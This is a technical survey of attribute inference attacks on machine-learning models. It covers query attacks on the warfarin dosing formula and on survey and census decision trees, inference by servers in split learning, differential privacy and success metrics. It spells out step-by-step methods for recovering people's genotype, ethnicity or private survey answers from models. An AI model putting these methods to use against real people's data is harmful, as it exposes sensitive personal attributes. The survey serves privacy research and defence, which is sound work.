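# Inferring sensitive attributes from machine-learning models through queries and through split learning

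## What the attacker wants, sees and already knows

An attribute inference attack tries to recover one hidden fact about a person from a machine-learning system that has processed the person's data. That fact, the sensitive attribute, may be a genotype, an ethnicity or an answer to a survey. The attacker typically holds an incomplete record of the person, the target record, and wants the missing value. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, an early demonstration, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to help predict patients' genetic markers. Their attacker sends queries to a finished model from outside. In split learning, which dates from 2018, a client that holds the data and a server with more computing power train one neural network together, so the attacker can be a participant in the training.

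Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, assembled 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and trained a neural network on 50,000 of them. The network predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient underwent from the patient's age, gender, ethnicity, admitting diagnosis, length of stay, charges and a few other details. The attacker knows everything in a patient's record, including the procedure, except ethnicity. The attack succeeds if it reveals whether the patient is Hispanic, as about 28% of the patients are. A record can be written as a triple (v, t, y), where v stands for the known attributes, t for the sensitive one and y for the label, which is the correct answer the model should predict. The attacker starts from v and y, uses the model, and returns a guess at t.

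### Querying a finished model

A query attacker has black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but can't see its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A company that charges per prediction gives this access to any paying customer. The output depends on the model and its owner. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, may return only a label, such as the name of an operation, or it may also return confidence scores, one probability for each class. A single query to the Texas network can therefore return a hundred numbers. A regression model returns a quantity, such as a dose of warfarin. Experiments usually let the attacker send as many queries as the attack needs and assume that the attacker does not tamper with the model. An attacker with white-box access can also read the parameters and the values inside the network.

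The query attacker writes the model's inputs, which include the patient's real ethnicity only when the attacker happens to guess it. Anything the attacker learns from the model must therefore come from how its outputs differ between guesses.

### Training one network in two parts

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its activations. Training runs a record forward through the chain, measures the error of the prediction (the loss) and then works backwards to find how the loss changes with each parameter. These rates of change are the gradients, and every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, cut the chain in two. The client keeps the data and the first layers, up to the cut layer, and the server holds the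 rest. One training step then runs like this:

1. The client passes a record x through its layers and obtains the activations at the cut layer, a = f_client(x). These are the smashed data.
2. The client sends a to the server, together with the label y.
3. The server passes a through the remaining layers, obtains the prediction ŷ = f_server(a) and computes the loss ℓ(ŷ, y).
4. The server works backwards from the loss to the cut layer, updates its own parameters and obtains g = ∂ℓ/∂a, the gradient of the loss with respect to the smashed data.
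5. The server returns g. The client carries the backward pass through its own layers and updates them.

Gupta and Raskar use the chain rule to show that this produces the same network as ordinary training on one machine. Several clients can take turns, each starting from the client-side parameters the previous one left. *TL++* (2026) still describes the step with the same exchange of activations and gradient.

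Split learning is attractive partly because it requires less computation from each client. *Split learning for health* by Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) compares it with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network. On an image-recognition task with 100 clients, each client needed 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning.

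The other attraction is that raw records never leave the client. Gupta and Raskar defended the scheme's privacy by arguing that the server could not feasibly find the client's parameters by trial and error. A fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, so trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe for a layer with 4,096 outputs. But an attacker who wants a single attribute doesn't need the parameters. A server that knows the ethnicity of some patients can train a classifier, called an attack model, on those patients' smashed data and use it to infer the ethnicity of the others.

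The server also has more informative data than a query attacker. Smashed data are computed from the real record, including the true value of the sensitive attribute if the network uses that attribute as an input. They can also reveal an attribute that isn't a separate input. *ML-Doctor* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts age from profile photos, which can also learn to predict race. Its internal values then carry information about race.

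An honest-but-curious server, which many papers call "semi-honest" or "passive", follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. A malicious or active server may also return false gradients to steer what the client's layers learn.

In the basic protocol the server also receives the labels, which in a hospital may be diagnoses. In the U-shaped variant, used in *Split Without a Leak* (2023), the client keeps the labels and runs the last layers itself. It sends its smashed data to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns the result. The client then completes the prediction and compares it with the labels. The backward pass follows the same route in reverse. The server still receives the smashed data, along with gradients that depend on the labels. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for attacks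 that recover labels from gradients.

After training, the client and server can keep using the divided network to make predictions, which is called split inference. Split inference needs no gradients or updates (Khan and Michalas, 2025, *Oops!... They Stole it Again*), but the client still sends smashed data for every new record. The server can therefore keep inferring attributes from that data, though it can no longer steer the client's layers.

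### Knowledge the attacker brings

A threat model states what an attacker knows as well as what access the attacker has. Most query attacks assume that the attacker knows every attribute of the target record except the one being inferred, though *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) also tests attackers who lack some of the others. Most also assume that the attacker knows the true label, which is plausible when the label is, say, an occupation, but less so when it is medical. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) reports the objection that an attacker would seldom know a patient's warfarin dose, because the dose is itself sensitive.

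The attacker may also know base rates, meaning how common each value of the sensitive attribute is in the population. Fredrikson and colleagues point out that published studies commonly contain these rates. Some attacks also use how often the model predicts one class when another is true. Others require less information. For example, the attacker in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) has labels, confidence scores, the non-sensitive attributes and a list of the sensitive attribute's possible values, but neither base rates nor any records from a similar population.

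Such records, the auxiliary data, greatly affect what an experiment can prove. An attacker with thousands of complete records can learn how ethnicity correlates with diagnosis, age and charges without using the model. Using those correlations to fill in a missing value is called imputation, and a fair test compares the attack with imputation from the same data. Jayaraman and Evans therefore vary how many records the attacker holds, from 5,000 down to 50, and whether those records come from the same population as the training data. In split learning, the server can also use auxiliary data as the known examples on which it trains its attack model.

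### Training members and current users

Papers use one term for attacks on two groups of people. Some targets contributed their records to the training set. Others never did, and a hospital or a bank is putting their details through the model now. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, separate training members from the general population with a formal experiment. A coin toss decides whether the target comes from the training set or from the population at large. The attacker receives the partial record and the model, and has to name the sensitive attribute. The attacker's advantage is

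Adv = Pr[correct guess | target from the training set] − Pr[correct guess | target from the population].

An attack that names the right ethnicity for 70% of the training patients and for 70% of everyone else has an advantage of zero. On this view, the attacker has exploited a pattern in the population, and nobody lost anything by contributing a record. Jayaraman and Evans accept that this differs from leaking information about the training records. But, following Graham Cormode, they still see a privacy risk whenever a model lets someone guess more accurately about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

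The advantage measure is useful to someone deciding whether to contribute data, but of little use to someone who only uses the model, because removing records from a training set cannot protect a person who was never in it. In split inference, the target is always a current user. In split training, contributors and users are the same people, because the server receives smashed data from the records that train the network.

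### Related attacks and the name "model inversion"

In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The answer alone can do harm if the set consists of patients with one disease. Property inference usually means learning something about a dataset as a whole, such as whether the recordings used to train a speech recogniser include speakers with a certain accent. Shabbir and colleagues, however, use the term for extracting sensitive attributes in split learning, which writers on query attacks would call attribute inference. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the entire input, such as the medical image from which a client's smashed data was computed.

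Older papers call attribute inference "model inversion" because the attack runs a model in reverse. The warfarin model predicts a dose from genotype and other details, and Fredrikson and colleagues worked back from the dose to the genotype. Fredrikson later used the same name for recovering faces from a face-recognition model, so it came to cover two different tasks. Mehnaz and colleagues keep the old name for attribute inference and call the other task typical instance reconstruction, since the recovered face must resemble the person but need not match any training image. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) follows a now common division, using "attribute inference" for recovering hidden fields in tables and "model inversion" for recovering the appearance of training images.

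"Attribute inference" has a newer use: guessing an author's age, location or income from their online posts with a language model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who puts the text into a prompt for a ready-made model. The model need not have processed anything about the author before, because the information leaks from the text itself. The paper's defences therefore alter the text before the author posts it. Results about this problem do not carry over to models that give away data they have handled, or vice versa.

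### Measuring success

Suppose the sensitive attribute is either positive (the person has the sensitive value) or negative. Every guess is then a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN), and the common measures combine the counts of these four outcomes.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all guesses that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged records that really are positive. Another name for it is positive predictive value.
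- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive records that the attack flags.
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1, always wrong, through 0, no better than chance, to 1, always right.

Now invent 1,000 records, 50 of them positive, and four attackers.

| Attacker | Records flagged | Of these, positive | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | MCC |
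|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Flags everybody | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags 60 likely records | 60 | 30 | 95.0% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Flags only the 20 likeliest | 20 | 18 | 96.6% | 90% | 36% | 0.56 |

The attacker who flags nobody is right 950 times out of 1,000, has sent no query and has identified no one. The attacker who flags 60 records has exactly the same accuracy and has found 30 of the 50 people. Accuracy cannot tell them apart. Recall on its own fails the other way, because flagging everybody earns a perfect score. Mehnaz and colleagues recommend the MCC for this reason: it gives 0 to anyone who always returns the same answer, however lopsided the population. (The formula then reads zero divided by zero, and they count the result as 0.)

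Even the MCC averages over everyone, while the harm may fall on a few people. An attacker who wants to expose some Hispanic patients, or blackmail some people with a rare disease, does not need a prediction for every record. Jayaraman and Evans therefore rank the candidates by the attack's score, take the k highest and report the positive predictive value among them. In the invented example this is 90% for k = 20, so the attack exposes 18 people even though it misses 32 others. The figure means little without the base rate. Picking records at random would give 5% here and about 28% for Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data. Even a value far above the base rate may come entirely from population statistics rather than from the model.

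### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can influence what a procedure outputs. It is a property of the training procedure and not of any one finished model. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in one record. In the form that Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, give, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

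Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, normally far below one divided by the number of records. With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure ε-differential privacy, and one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Jayaraman and Evans pointed out in 2019 that at ε = 10, an output with a probability of 0.0001 when someone's record is absent may have a probability of 0.9999 when it is present. Yeom and colleagues prove that under pure ε-differential privacy, a membership-inference attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, cannot exceed e^ε − 1. Since no advantage can be larger than 1, that bound is informative only for ε below about 0.69.

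The guarantee also depends on the unit of protection. If one patient contributes ten records, a record-level guarantee covers each record individually, but protecting the patient requires the inequality to hold for datasets that differ in all ten.

The definition does not fully protect against attribute inference. It compares training with and without one record, so it leaves intact any pattern that thousands of other records support, and an attacker can use that pattern to infer a sensitive attribute of someone who contributed no data. In split learning, a guarantee for the finished network also does not cover the smashed data that the client sent to the server during training.

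## Trying every candidate value: the first query attack

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Much of the difference is genetic. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium therefore published a formula that predicts a patient's dose from genotype, age, race, weight, medication and other details. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use such a formula in reverse, to infer a patient's details from the dose.

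The attack is plausible because genotype strongly affects the warfarin dose. In the formula Fredrikson and colleagues presented in their 2014 conference talk, two copies of the uncommon variant of VKORC1 lower the square root of the weekly dose by about 1.7. A patient who would need 42 mg a week with two copies of the common variant would need only about 23 mg with two copies of the uncommon one, so a low dose is evidence about the gene. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits the warfarin study with introducing attribute inference, and *Taipan* (2026) still describes the same loop of queries as the foundation of attacks on tabular data.

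### The attack step by step

The attacker knows the patient's stable dose y, the other attributes v, the base rate of each genotype and the typical size of the formula's errors.

1. Complete the target record with one possible genotype t.
2. Query the model with the completed record and note the output f(v, t).
3. Score how well the output fits the known dose. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the score is exp(−(y − f(v, t))² / 2σ²).
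4. Multiply the score by the base rate of that genotype to get its weight.
5. Repeat for every other genotype and return the one with the greatest weight.

In this example, an invented gene has three genotypes, P, Q and R. The patient takes 24 mg a week, and the formula's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg.

| Genotype | Base rate | Predicted dose | Fit to a dose of 24 | Weight | Posterior |
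|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 38 | 0.216 | 0.097 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.35 | 30 | 0.755 | 0.264 | 0.48 |
| R | 0.20 | 22 | 0.969 | 0.194 | 0.35 |

The posterior is the probability of a genotype after the attacker accounts for the dose, and it equals its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The three queries change the attacker's best guess from P to Q. R fits the dose best, but it is so rare that its posterior is lower than Q's.

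The result also depends on the formula's precision. With a standard deviation of 20 mg, all three predictions would fit the dose fairly well, and the attacker would go back to guessing P, at 0.40 against 0.38 for Q. When a model predicts poorly, the attacker learns little beyond the base rates.

If the attacker also doesn't know another attribute, the attack tries every combination of values and adds up the weights for each genotype. The warfarin data group age into eight bands, so an attacker who doesn't know the patient's age needs 3 × 8 = 24 queries instead of three.

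### Where the rule comes from

The attacker wants the value of t that is most probable given everything known. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr[t | v, y] = Pr[v, t, y] / Pr[v, y] ∝ Pr[y | v, t] · Pr[v, t].

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can ignore it. The attacker knows neither of the two remaining factors and needs a substitute for each.

Pr[v, t] is how common a complete combination of attributes is. The attacker has only the base rate of each attribute taken separately, and many different populations share the same separate base rates. Fredrikson and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes least beyond the known facts. Given only separate base rates, that is the distribution in which all the attributes are independent:

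Pr[v, t] = Pr[t] · Pr[v₁] · Pr[v₂] · …

For Pr[y | v, t], the attacker uses the model's record of errors. Let π(y, y′) be the probability that the true outcome is y when the model outputs y′. Researchers often publish a standard error alongside a regression, and that is enough to estimate π. For a classifier, the attacker can use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class when each class is true. The factors for v are the same for every candidate, so they drop out too, and what remains is

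t* = the value of t that maximises Pr[t] · π(y, f(v, t)).

Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori estimate. Always choosing the most probable value minimises the expected number of wrong guesses, so Fredrikson and colleagues describe their attack as optimal for an attacker with this information. They add that it may perform poorly if the separate base rates are a poor guide to how attributes combine in the population.

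The attack's weak point is its assumption that attributes are independent. Lantz, one of the co-authors, concedes in the thesis *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records* (2016) that they usually aren't, but argues that an attacker with only separate base rates can't do better than assume they are. Jayaraman and Evans call the assumption very strong. Where attributes are correlated, they replace Pr[t] with Pr[t | v], the rate among people who share the target's known attributes.

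Suppose the rates among patients of the target's age and ethnicity in the invented example are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The same three queries now raise R's probability from 0.60 to 0.70. R was already the best guess before the first query, so most of the attacker's confidence comes from imputation.

### Results on warfarin patients

The consortium's records came from 21 sites in nine countries. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients and held back 853 others for validation. They used this public data as a stand-in for similar medical records that hospitals keep private. Their attacker knew either basic demographics (age band, race, height and weight) or the whole record except the genotype. For comparison, they trained an "ideal" model to predict each genotype directly from the consortium's data.

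VKORC1 has three genotypes, and always guessing the most common one is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was correct for up to 58%, within about 5 points of the ideal model. CYP2C9 has six genotypes, and always guessing the most common one is correct for 75% of patients. Neither the attack nor the ideal model did better than that. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) reuses the warfarin data but reports results only for VKORC1, because CYP2C9 correlates weakly with dose and demographics.

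Accuracy makes the CYP2C9 result look more reassuring than it is. Lantz tested a version of the attack that skips the base rates, measuring both accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC shows how well an attack separates people with different genotypes, whatever the base rates, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Without base rates, accuracy on CYP2C9 fell to between 41% and 52%, far below the 75.6% that comes from always guessing the most common genotype, but the AUC reached 0.71 when the attacker had the full background. Putting the base rates back raised accuracy to about 75% and lowered the AUC to 0.54. So the formula reveals something about who carries the rarer variants, but the evidence is too weak to outweigh the high base rate of the most common genotype.

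VKORC1 has no such obstacle, because its genotypes are almost equally common, at 36%, 34% and 30%. Even without base rates, Lantz's version was right for 57.7% of the training patients. Base rates still help when the model gives little information about the genotype. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) compared several attacks on VKORC1, and the most successful one used the base rates. As the researchers added more noise to protect the model, that attack's advantage shrank to zero, while that of the attacks without base rates turned negative.

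The attack was somewhat more accurate for training patients than for validation patients, by about 3 points on VKORC1 (the paper's introduction gives 4) and 1.5 points on CYP2C9. The difference persisted on average when Fredrikson and colleagues redrew the two groups 100 times. For VKORC1, it disappeared in differentially private versions of the formula with ε of 1 or less. Yeom and colleagues ran an attribute inference attack on the same data and found that the advantage against training members grew as the model overfitted, or fitted the quirks of its training records more closely.

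These gaps are small compared with the 22-point gain over the base rate. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) counts only the 3-point gap as a possible leak, since the rest is ordinary statistics, and calls that gap negligible.

Lantz also compared publishing the formula with publishing the patient records, stripped of names. An attacker who looked up a training patient's known details in those records found the right genotype at least 97% of the time. For patients outside the data, the records gave the right VKORC1 genotype only 37% to 38% of the time, little better than guessing, while the formula gave it 52% to 55% of the time. Releasing a model instead of the data therefore protects the patients whose records were used to train it, but it can expose other people.

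### Survey answers in decision trees

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied the attack, previously used in medicine, to models on BigML. The company trains models for its customers and runs a marketplace where they can publish them. Owners choose between black-box access and white-box access, which lets others download the model. BigML showed the base rates and the confusion matrix in both cases, so an attacker had everything required to apply the rule.

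The models were decision trees, which sort a record by applying a series of tests to its attributes. Each route through the tests is a path, and the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training records that followed the same path.

One tree came from 332 usable responses to a survey of 553 people by the news site FiveThirtyEight. It predicts how a person likes their steak, and one of its inputs is whether the person has ever cheated on a partner. The other tree came from 16,127 usable rows of the General Social Survey (GSS), a large survey of US residents. It predicts how happy a person's marriage is, and one of its inputs is whether the person watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker tried to infer these two inputs.

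The baseline attacker in the table always answers "no". The ideal attacker has a tree trained on the same survey to predict the sensitive answer directly. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker | Steak: accuracy | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | GSS: accuracy | GSS: precision | GSS: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9 | none flagged | 0 | 82.0 | none flagged | 0 |
| Black-box | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
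| White-box | 86.4 | 100 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Ideal | 99.8 | 100 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 2.3 |

The GSS baseline of 82.0% is probably a misprint, since the other rows imply about 80.2%. Measured against 80.2%, the black-box attack does slightly worse than answering "no" every time, and about 60% of the people it flags are false positives. The tree behind the ideal attacker's near-perfect score on the steak survey was tested on its own training data, so it would not do as well on people outside that data.

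The white-box attack's perfect precision is based on few correct guesses. The percentages imply that about 57 respondents to the steak survey admitted cheating. Each attack found 12 of them, and the black-box attack also wrongly flagged two people. In the GSS, about 3,200 people answered "yes", and the white-box attack found roughly 22 of them.

The white-box attacker gained precision from one extra piece of information, the number of training records that followed each path. Base rates describe attributes one at a time, whereas these counts show which combinations occur together. Suppose that a target's known answers lead to one path if the sensitive answer is "yes" and to another if it is "no", and that 60 training records followed the "yes" path and 5 the "no" path. With base rates of 0.2 and 0.8, "yes" weighs 0.2 × 60 = 12 and "no" weighs 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the attacker answers "yes". (The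 paper's printed formula divides each candidate's counts by themselves, which would leave only the base rate. The example follows the paper's explanation that the counts supply information about combinations.)

Recall stayed low for the same reason. When "no" is four times as common as "yes", the attack guesses "yes" only if the "yes" path has more than four times as many records as the "no" path. Its few "yes" guesses are therefore reliable, but it misses nearly everyone else who answered "yes". On many paths, a tree may never use the sensitive attribute at all. Both answers then lead to the same path and the same count, so the attack guesses "no" because it is more common. In the GSS, even the ideal attacker found only 2.3% of the people who had answered "yes", so the other survey answers contained little that could have identified them.

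The counts describe the people in the training data, and the attack works much better on those people than on others. The researchers trained 100 new trees, each on a random half of the data. Precision was up to 70% higher and recall up to 20% higher for people in the training half. The researchers concluded that publishing such trees puts the respondents at risk. The black-box attacker doesn't see the counts, and several later studies tested how well the original rule works without them.

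### Running the black-box attack again

Mehnaz and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on a new GSS tree with 15,235 training records. The attack flagged 640 people and was right about 131 of them, a precision of 20.5%. Since 19.8% of all respondents had answered "yes", this was hardly better than picking names at random. Recall was 4.3%.

The error term causes part of the trouble. The derivation requires the probability that the true class is y when the model predicts y′. The 2015 paper and Mehnaz and colleagues define it the other way round, as the probability that the model predicts y′ when the true class is y. The difference matters when a tree gives nearly everyone the same answer, and this one predicts "very happy" for 13,828 of the 15,235 people.

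For people whose marriages are really "pretty happy", the tree predicts "very happy" 84% of the time and "pretty happy" 16% of the time. Under the reversed definition, a candidate answer that makes the tree predict wrongly therefore scores about five times as high as one that makes it predict correctly. Under the original definition, the correct prediction would score higher, at 0.58 against 0.30, but the attack would still have failed. A score twice as high can't outweigh a base rate four times as high, so the attacker would have answered "no" for almost everybody.

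The same researchers also tried to infer age group, with four possible values, from a tree trained on the steak survey. They report that the attack chose the 30–44 group for all 331 people. This seems inconsistent with the attack's rule. The tree predicts correctly for 96% of respondents, and for 75 of them only one age group leads to the correct prediction. Because the four groups are about equally common, the rule as written should have picked that group for each of those 75 people. The comparison may therefore understate what the original attack can do on this survey.

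### What the attack needs

The attack has to try every candidate, so the sensitive attribute must have few possible values. A yes-or-no attribute takes two queries per person, so Mehnaz and colleagues needed 70,444 queries to attack 35,222 people. An attacker can divide a continuous attribute such as income into bands and recover an approximate value. But each additional unknown multiplies the number of combinations. The face images in the 2015 paper have about 10,304 pixels, so no attacker could try every possible face. For these images, Fredrikson and colleagues instead adjusted an image step by step to raise the model's confidence in a chosen name.

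The sensitive attribute must also influence the output. Jayaraman and Evans trace the attack's success to the correlation between the attribute and the output. A model can use an attribute and still reveal almost nothing about it. For example, if a model only checks whether a patient's weight exceeds some threshold, its output can show at most which side of the threshold the weight is on. Mehnaz and colleagues consider attribute inference unrealistic for datasets with very many attributes, because each one has little effect on the prediction.

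Their results on US census data show how much this matters even when there are few attributes. The tree predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker wants to know whether the person is married. Since 47.9% of people in the data are married, the base rates are nearly even, and a modest difference in fit is enough to decide the guess. The attack flagged 4,299 people as married and was right about 88% of them, but it found only 22% of the married people. Changing the marital status altered the tree's prediction for just 9,263 of the 35,222 people. For the other 25,959, both queries returned the same answer, so the attacker could only guess the more common value, "single".

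## Attacks that use confidence scores, bare labels or a membership test

Two queries that return the same label can still return different confidence scores. Several later attacks use that difference, while others need less information than the original attack does. Most still query the model once for each candidate value, but the rule for choosing among the candidates changes, as does the knowledge the attacker needs to apply it.

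### Testing each completed record for membership

A model that overfits makes smaller errors on its training records than on others. So if the target's record was in the training set, the version with the true sensitive value should look more like a training record than a version with a wrong value. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) turned this idea into an attack in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, an early version of the paper that defined the advantage measure. The attacker knows the label, the other attributes and the base rates, and has a membership test that returns yes or no.

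1. Complete the target record with each possible value.
2. Run the membership test on each completed record and keep the values that pass.
3. Return the value with the highest base rate among those that passed. If none passed, give no answer.

A simple membership test for a regression such as the warfarin formula can check whether the error is smaller than the formula's typical error on its training data. For a classifier, the test can compare the loss with the average training loss, which developers often publish. Either test takes one query per candidate value, so a gene with three genotypes takes three queries.

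A cruder version picks one value at random and returns it only if the completed record passes the membership test. With m possible values, the attacker picks the right one with probability 1/m, so this attack's advantage is exactly 1/m of the membership test's advantage. For example, a test with an advantage of 0.30 gives the attack an advantage of 0.10 on a gene with three genotypes. An attribute inference attack can also be used to test membership. Someone with a complete record can withhold the sensitive value, run the attack and conclude that the record was in the training set if the guess is right. The membership advantage then equals the attribute advantage.

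On the warfarin data, trying every value gave a larger advantage than picking one at random. It also beat Fredrikson and colleagues' original attack, particularly when the formula overfitted. Yeom and colleagues then tried to infer from Netflix data whether a user had rated a particular film. No attack worked well on this data, and trying every value was often slightly worse than picking one at random.

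The advantage also depends on how strongly the sensitive attribute affects the output. Suppose the attribute has two equally common values, and switching between them changes a regression's output by τ. If the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_S for training members and σ_D for other people, the original attack has the advantage

Adv = Φ(τ / 2σ_S) − Φ(τ / 2σ_D),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2. At τ = 2, the attack is right for 84% of members and 69% of others, an advantage of 0.15. At τ = 10, it is right for more than 99% of both groups, and the advantage is below 0.01.

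A test that compares the error or loss with a threshold depends on overfitting. If the model's errors are as large for members as for other people, the test can't separate the two groups, and the attack has no advantage. Other tests can succeed without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues show this with a training procedure that deliberately leaks membership to a colluding attacker, even when the models barely overfit. The membership attack also fails if the sensitive attribute barely changes the output, since the candidates will usually all pass or all fail.

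A yes-or-no test also discards information. Instead of using the test, Jayaraman and Evans directly compared the model's confidence in the true label across candidate values of the sensitive attribute. One variant returns the value that gives the highest confidence. The other first multiplies each confidence by Pr[t | v], the rate of that value among people who share the target's known attributes. The attacker needs auxiliary data to estimate this rate.

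Suppose the Texas network gives a patient's true procedure a confidence of 0.62 if the record lists the patient as Hispanic and 0.58 if it doesn't, and that 25% of similar patients are Hispanic.

| Rule | Hispanic | Not Hispanic | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test, threshold 0.55 | passes | passes | Not Hispanic (more common) |
| Membership test, threshold 0.60 | passes | fails | Hispanic |
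| Membership test, threshold 0.65 | fails | fails | None |
| Highest confidence | 0.62 | 0.58 | Hispanic |
| Confidence × rate | 0.155 | 0.435 | Not Hispanic |

Without the weighting, a confidence difference of 0.04 decides the guess, however rare the value is, whereas the weighted variant would change its answer only if the confidence for "Hispanic" were more than three times the other. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that most of the weighted variant's success comes from the population rates rather than the model.

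### Comparing labels and confidence scores

Mehnaz and colleagues designed an attack for someone who knows neither the base rates nor the model's confusion matrix. The attacker knows the target's other attributes and true label. Each query returns a predicted label and the model's confidence in that prediction. The researchers reason that the model was trained on the record with its true sensitive value, so a query with that value is more likely to return the right label, and with high confidence.

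The table applies the rule's three cases to three invented people who all earn more than $50,000. Confidence scores are in brackets.

| Case | Query with "single" | Query with "married" | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value gives the true label | under $50,000 (0.70) | over $50,000 (0.55) | Married |
| Both values give it | over $50,000 (0.81) | over $50,000 (0.78) | Single |
| Neither value gives it | under $50,000 (0.93) | under $50,000 (0.64) | Married |

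In the first case, the attacker chooses the value that gives the true label and ignores the scores. In the second, the attacker chooses the value with the higher score. In the third, every prediction is wrong, so the attacker chooses the value whose prediction has the lowest score. If there are more than two candidates and several give the true label, the attacker compares the scores of only those.

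The attack takes one query per candidate value, as before. Because it ignores base rates, it can flag people with a rare attribute, which the original attack seldom does, but it also wrongly flags many people. It treats a gap of 0.03 between two scores the same as a gap of 0.60. The published rule also doesn't include a way to break ties, which occur whenever a decision tree doesn't use the sensitive attribute for the target's record.

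### Training an attack model on labels alone

A model owner can round the confidence scores, add noise to them or withhold them. Mehnaz and colleagues' second attack needs only the predicted labels, so none of these measures stops it.

1. Query the model with every candidate value for every record in the target dataset.
2. Keep the records for which exactly one value gives the true label, and assume that this value is correct.
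3. Train an attack model on these records to predict the sensitive attribute from the other attributes and the true label.
4. Use the attack model to infer the sensitive attribute for everyone.

This attack uses the same number of queries as the confidence-score attack but needs more data. It requires the known attributes and true labels of a whole set of people, while the confidence-score attack can target one person. Once the attack model exists, it can make guesses about more people without further queries.

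The assumption in step 2 is often wrong. The attacker collected 2,387 records from a decision tree trained on the General Social Survey (GSS) and assigned the right value to 1,555 (65%) of them. Only 353 of the 2,387 people had answered "yes" to the question about X-rated films, so assigning "no" to everyone would have been right for 85%. A neural network trained on the same survey yielded 1,011 records, 56% of them correct. With the census data, the tree yielded 9,263 records, 78% of them correct, and the network yielded 9,960, 75% of them correct.

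Label-only access remains a current threat model. *Robust Privacy*, for instance, uses a label-only attack of its own to evaluate a defence.

### Results on three datasets

Mehnaz and colleagues attacked decision trees and neural networks trained on the GSS and the census data, and a decision tree trained on FiveThirtyEight's steak survey. They left out the steak-survey network because it predicted only 34% of answers correctly. Each table cell gives precision, recall and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

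| Model and sensitive attribute | Base rate | Original attack | Confidence scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS tree: watched an X-rated film | 19.8% | 20% / 4% / 0.00 | 25% / 49% / 0.11 | 21% / 59% / 0.04 |
| GSS network: same | 19.8% | 17% / 0.03% / 0.00 | 23% / 40% / 0.05 | 23% / 41% / 0.05 |
| Census tree: married | 47.9% | 88% / 22% / 0.30 | 86% / 45% / 0.44 | 86% / 45% / 0.44 |
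| Census network: same | 47.9% | 85% / 21% / 0.28 | 86% / 44% / 0.44 | 86% / 45% / 0.44 |
| Steak tree: drinks alcohol | 80.4% | 80% / 100% / 0.00 | 85% / 52% / 0.10 | 84% / 74% / 0.15 |

On the census data, both new attacks found about twice as many married people as the original attack, at similar precision. The GSS results were much weaker. Against the GSS tree, the confidence-score attack flagged 5,863 people with a precision of 25.4%, compared with 19.8% for picking people at random. Against the GSS network, both attacks were only slightly better than chance.

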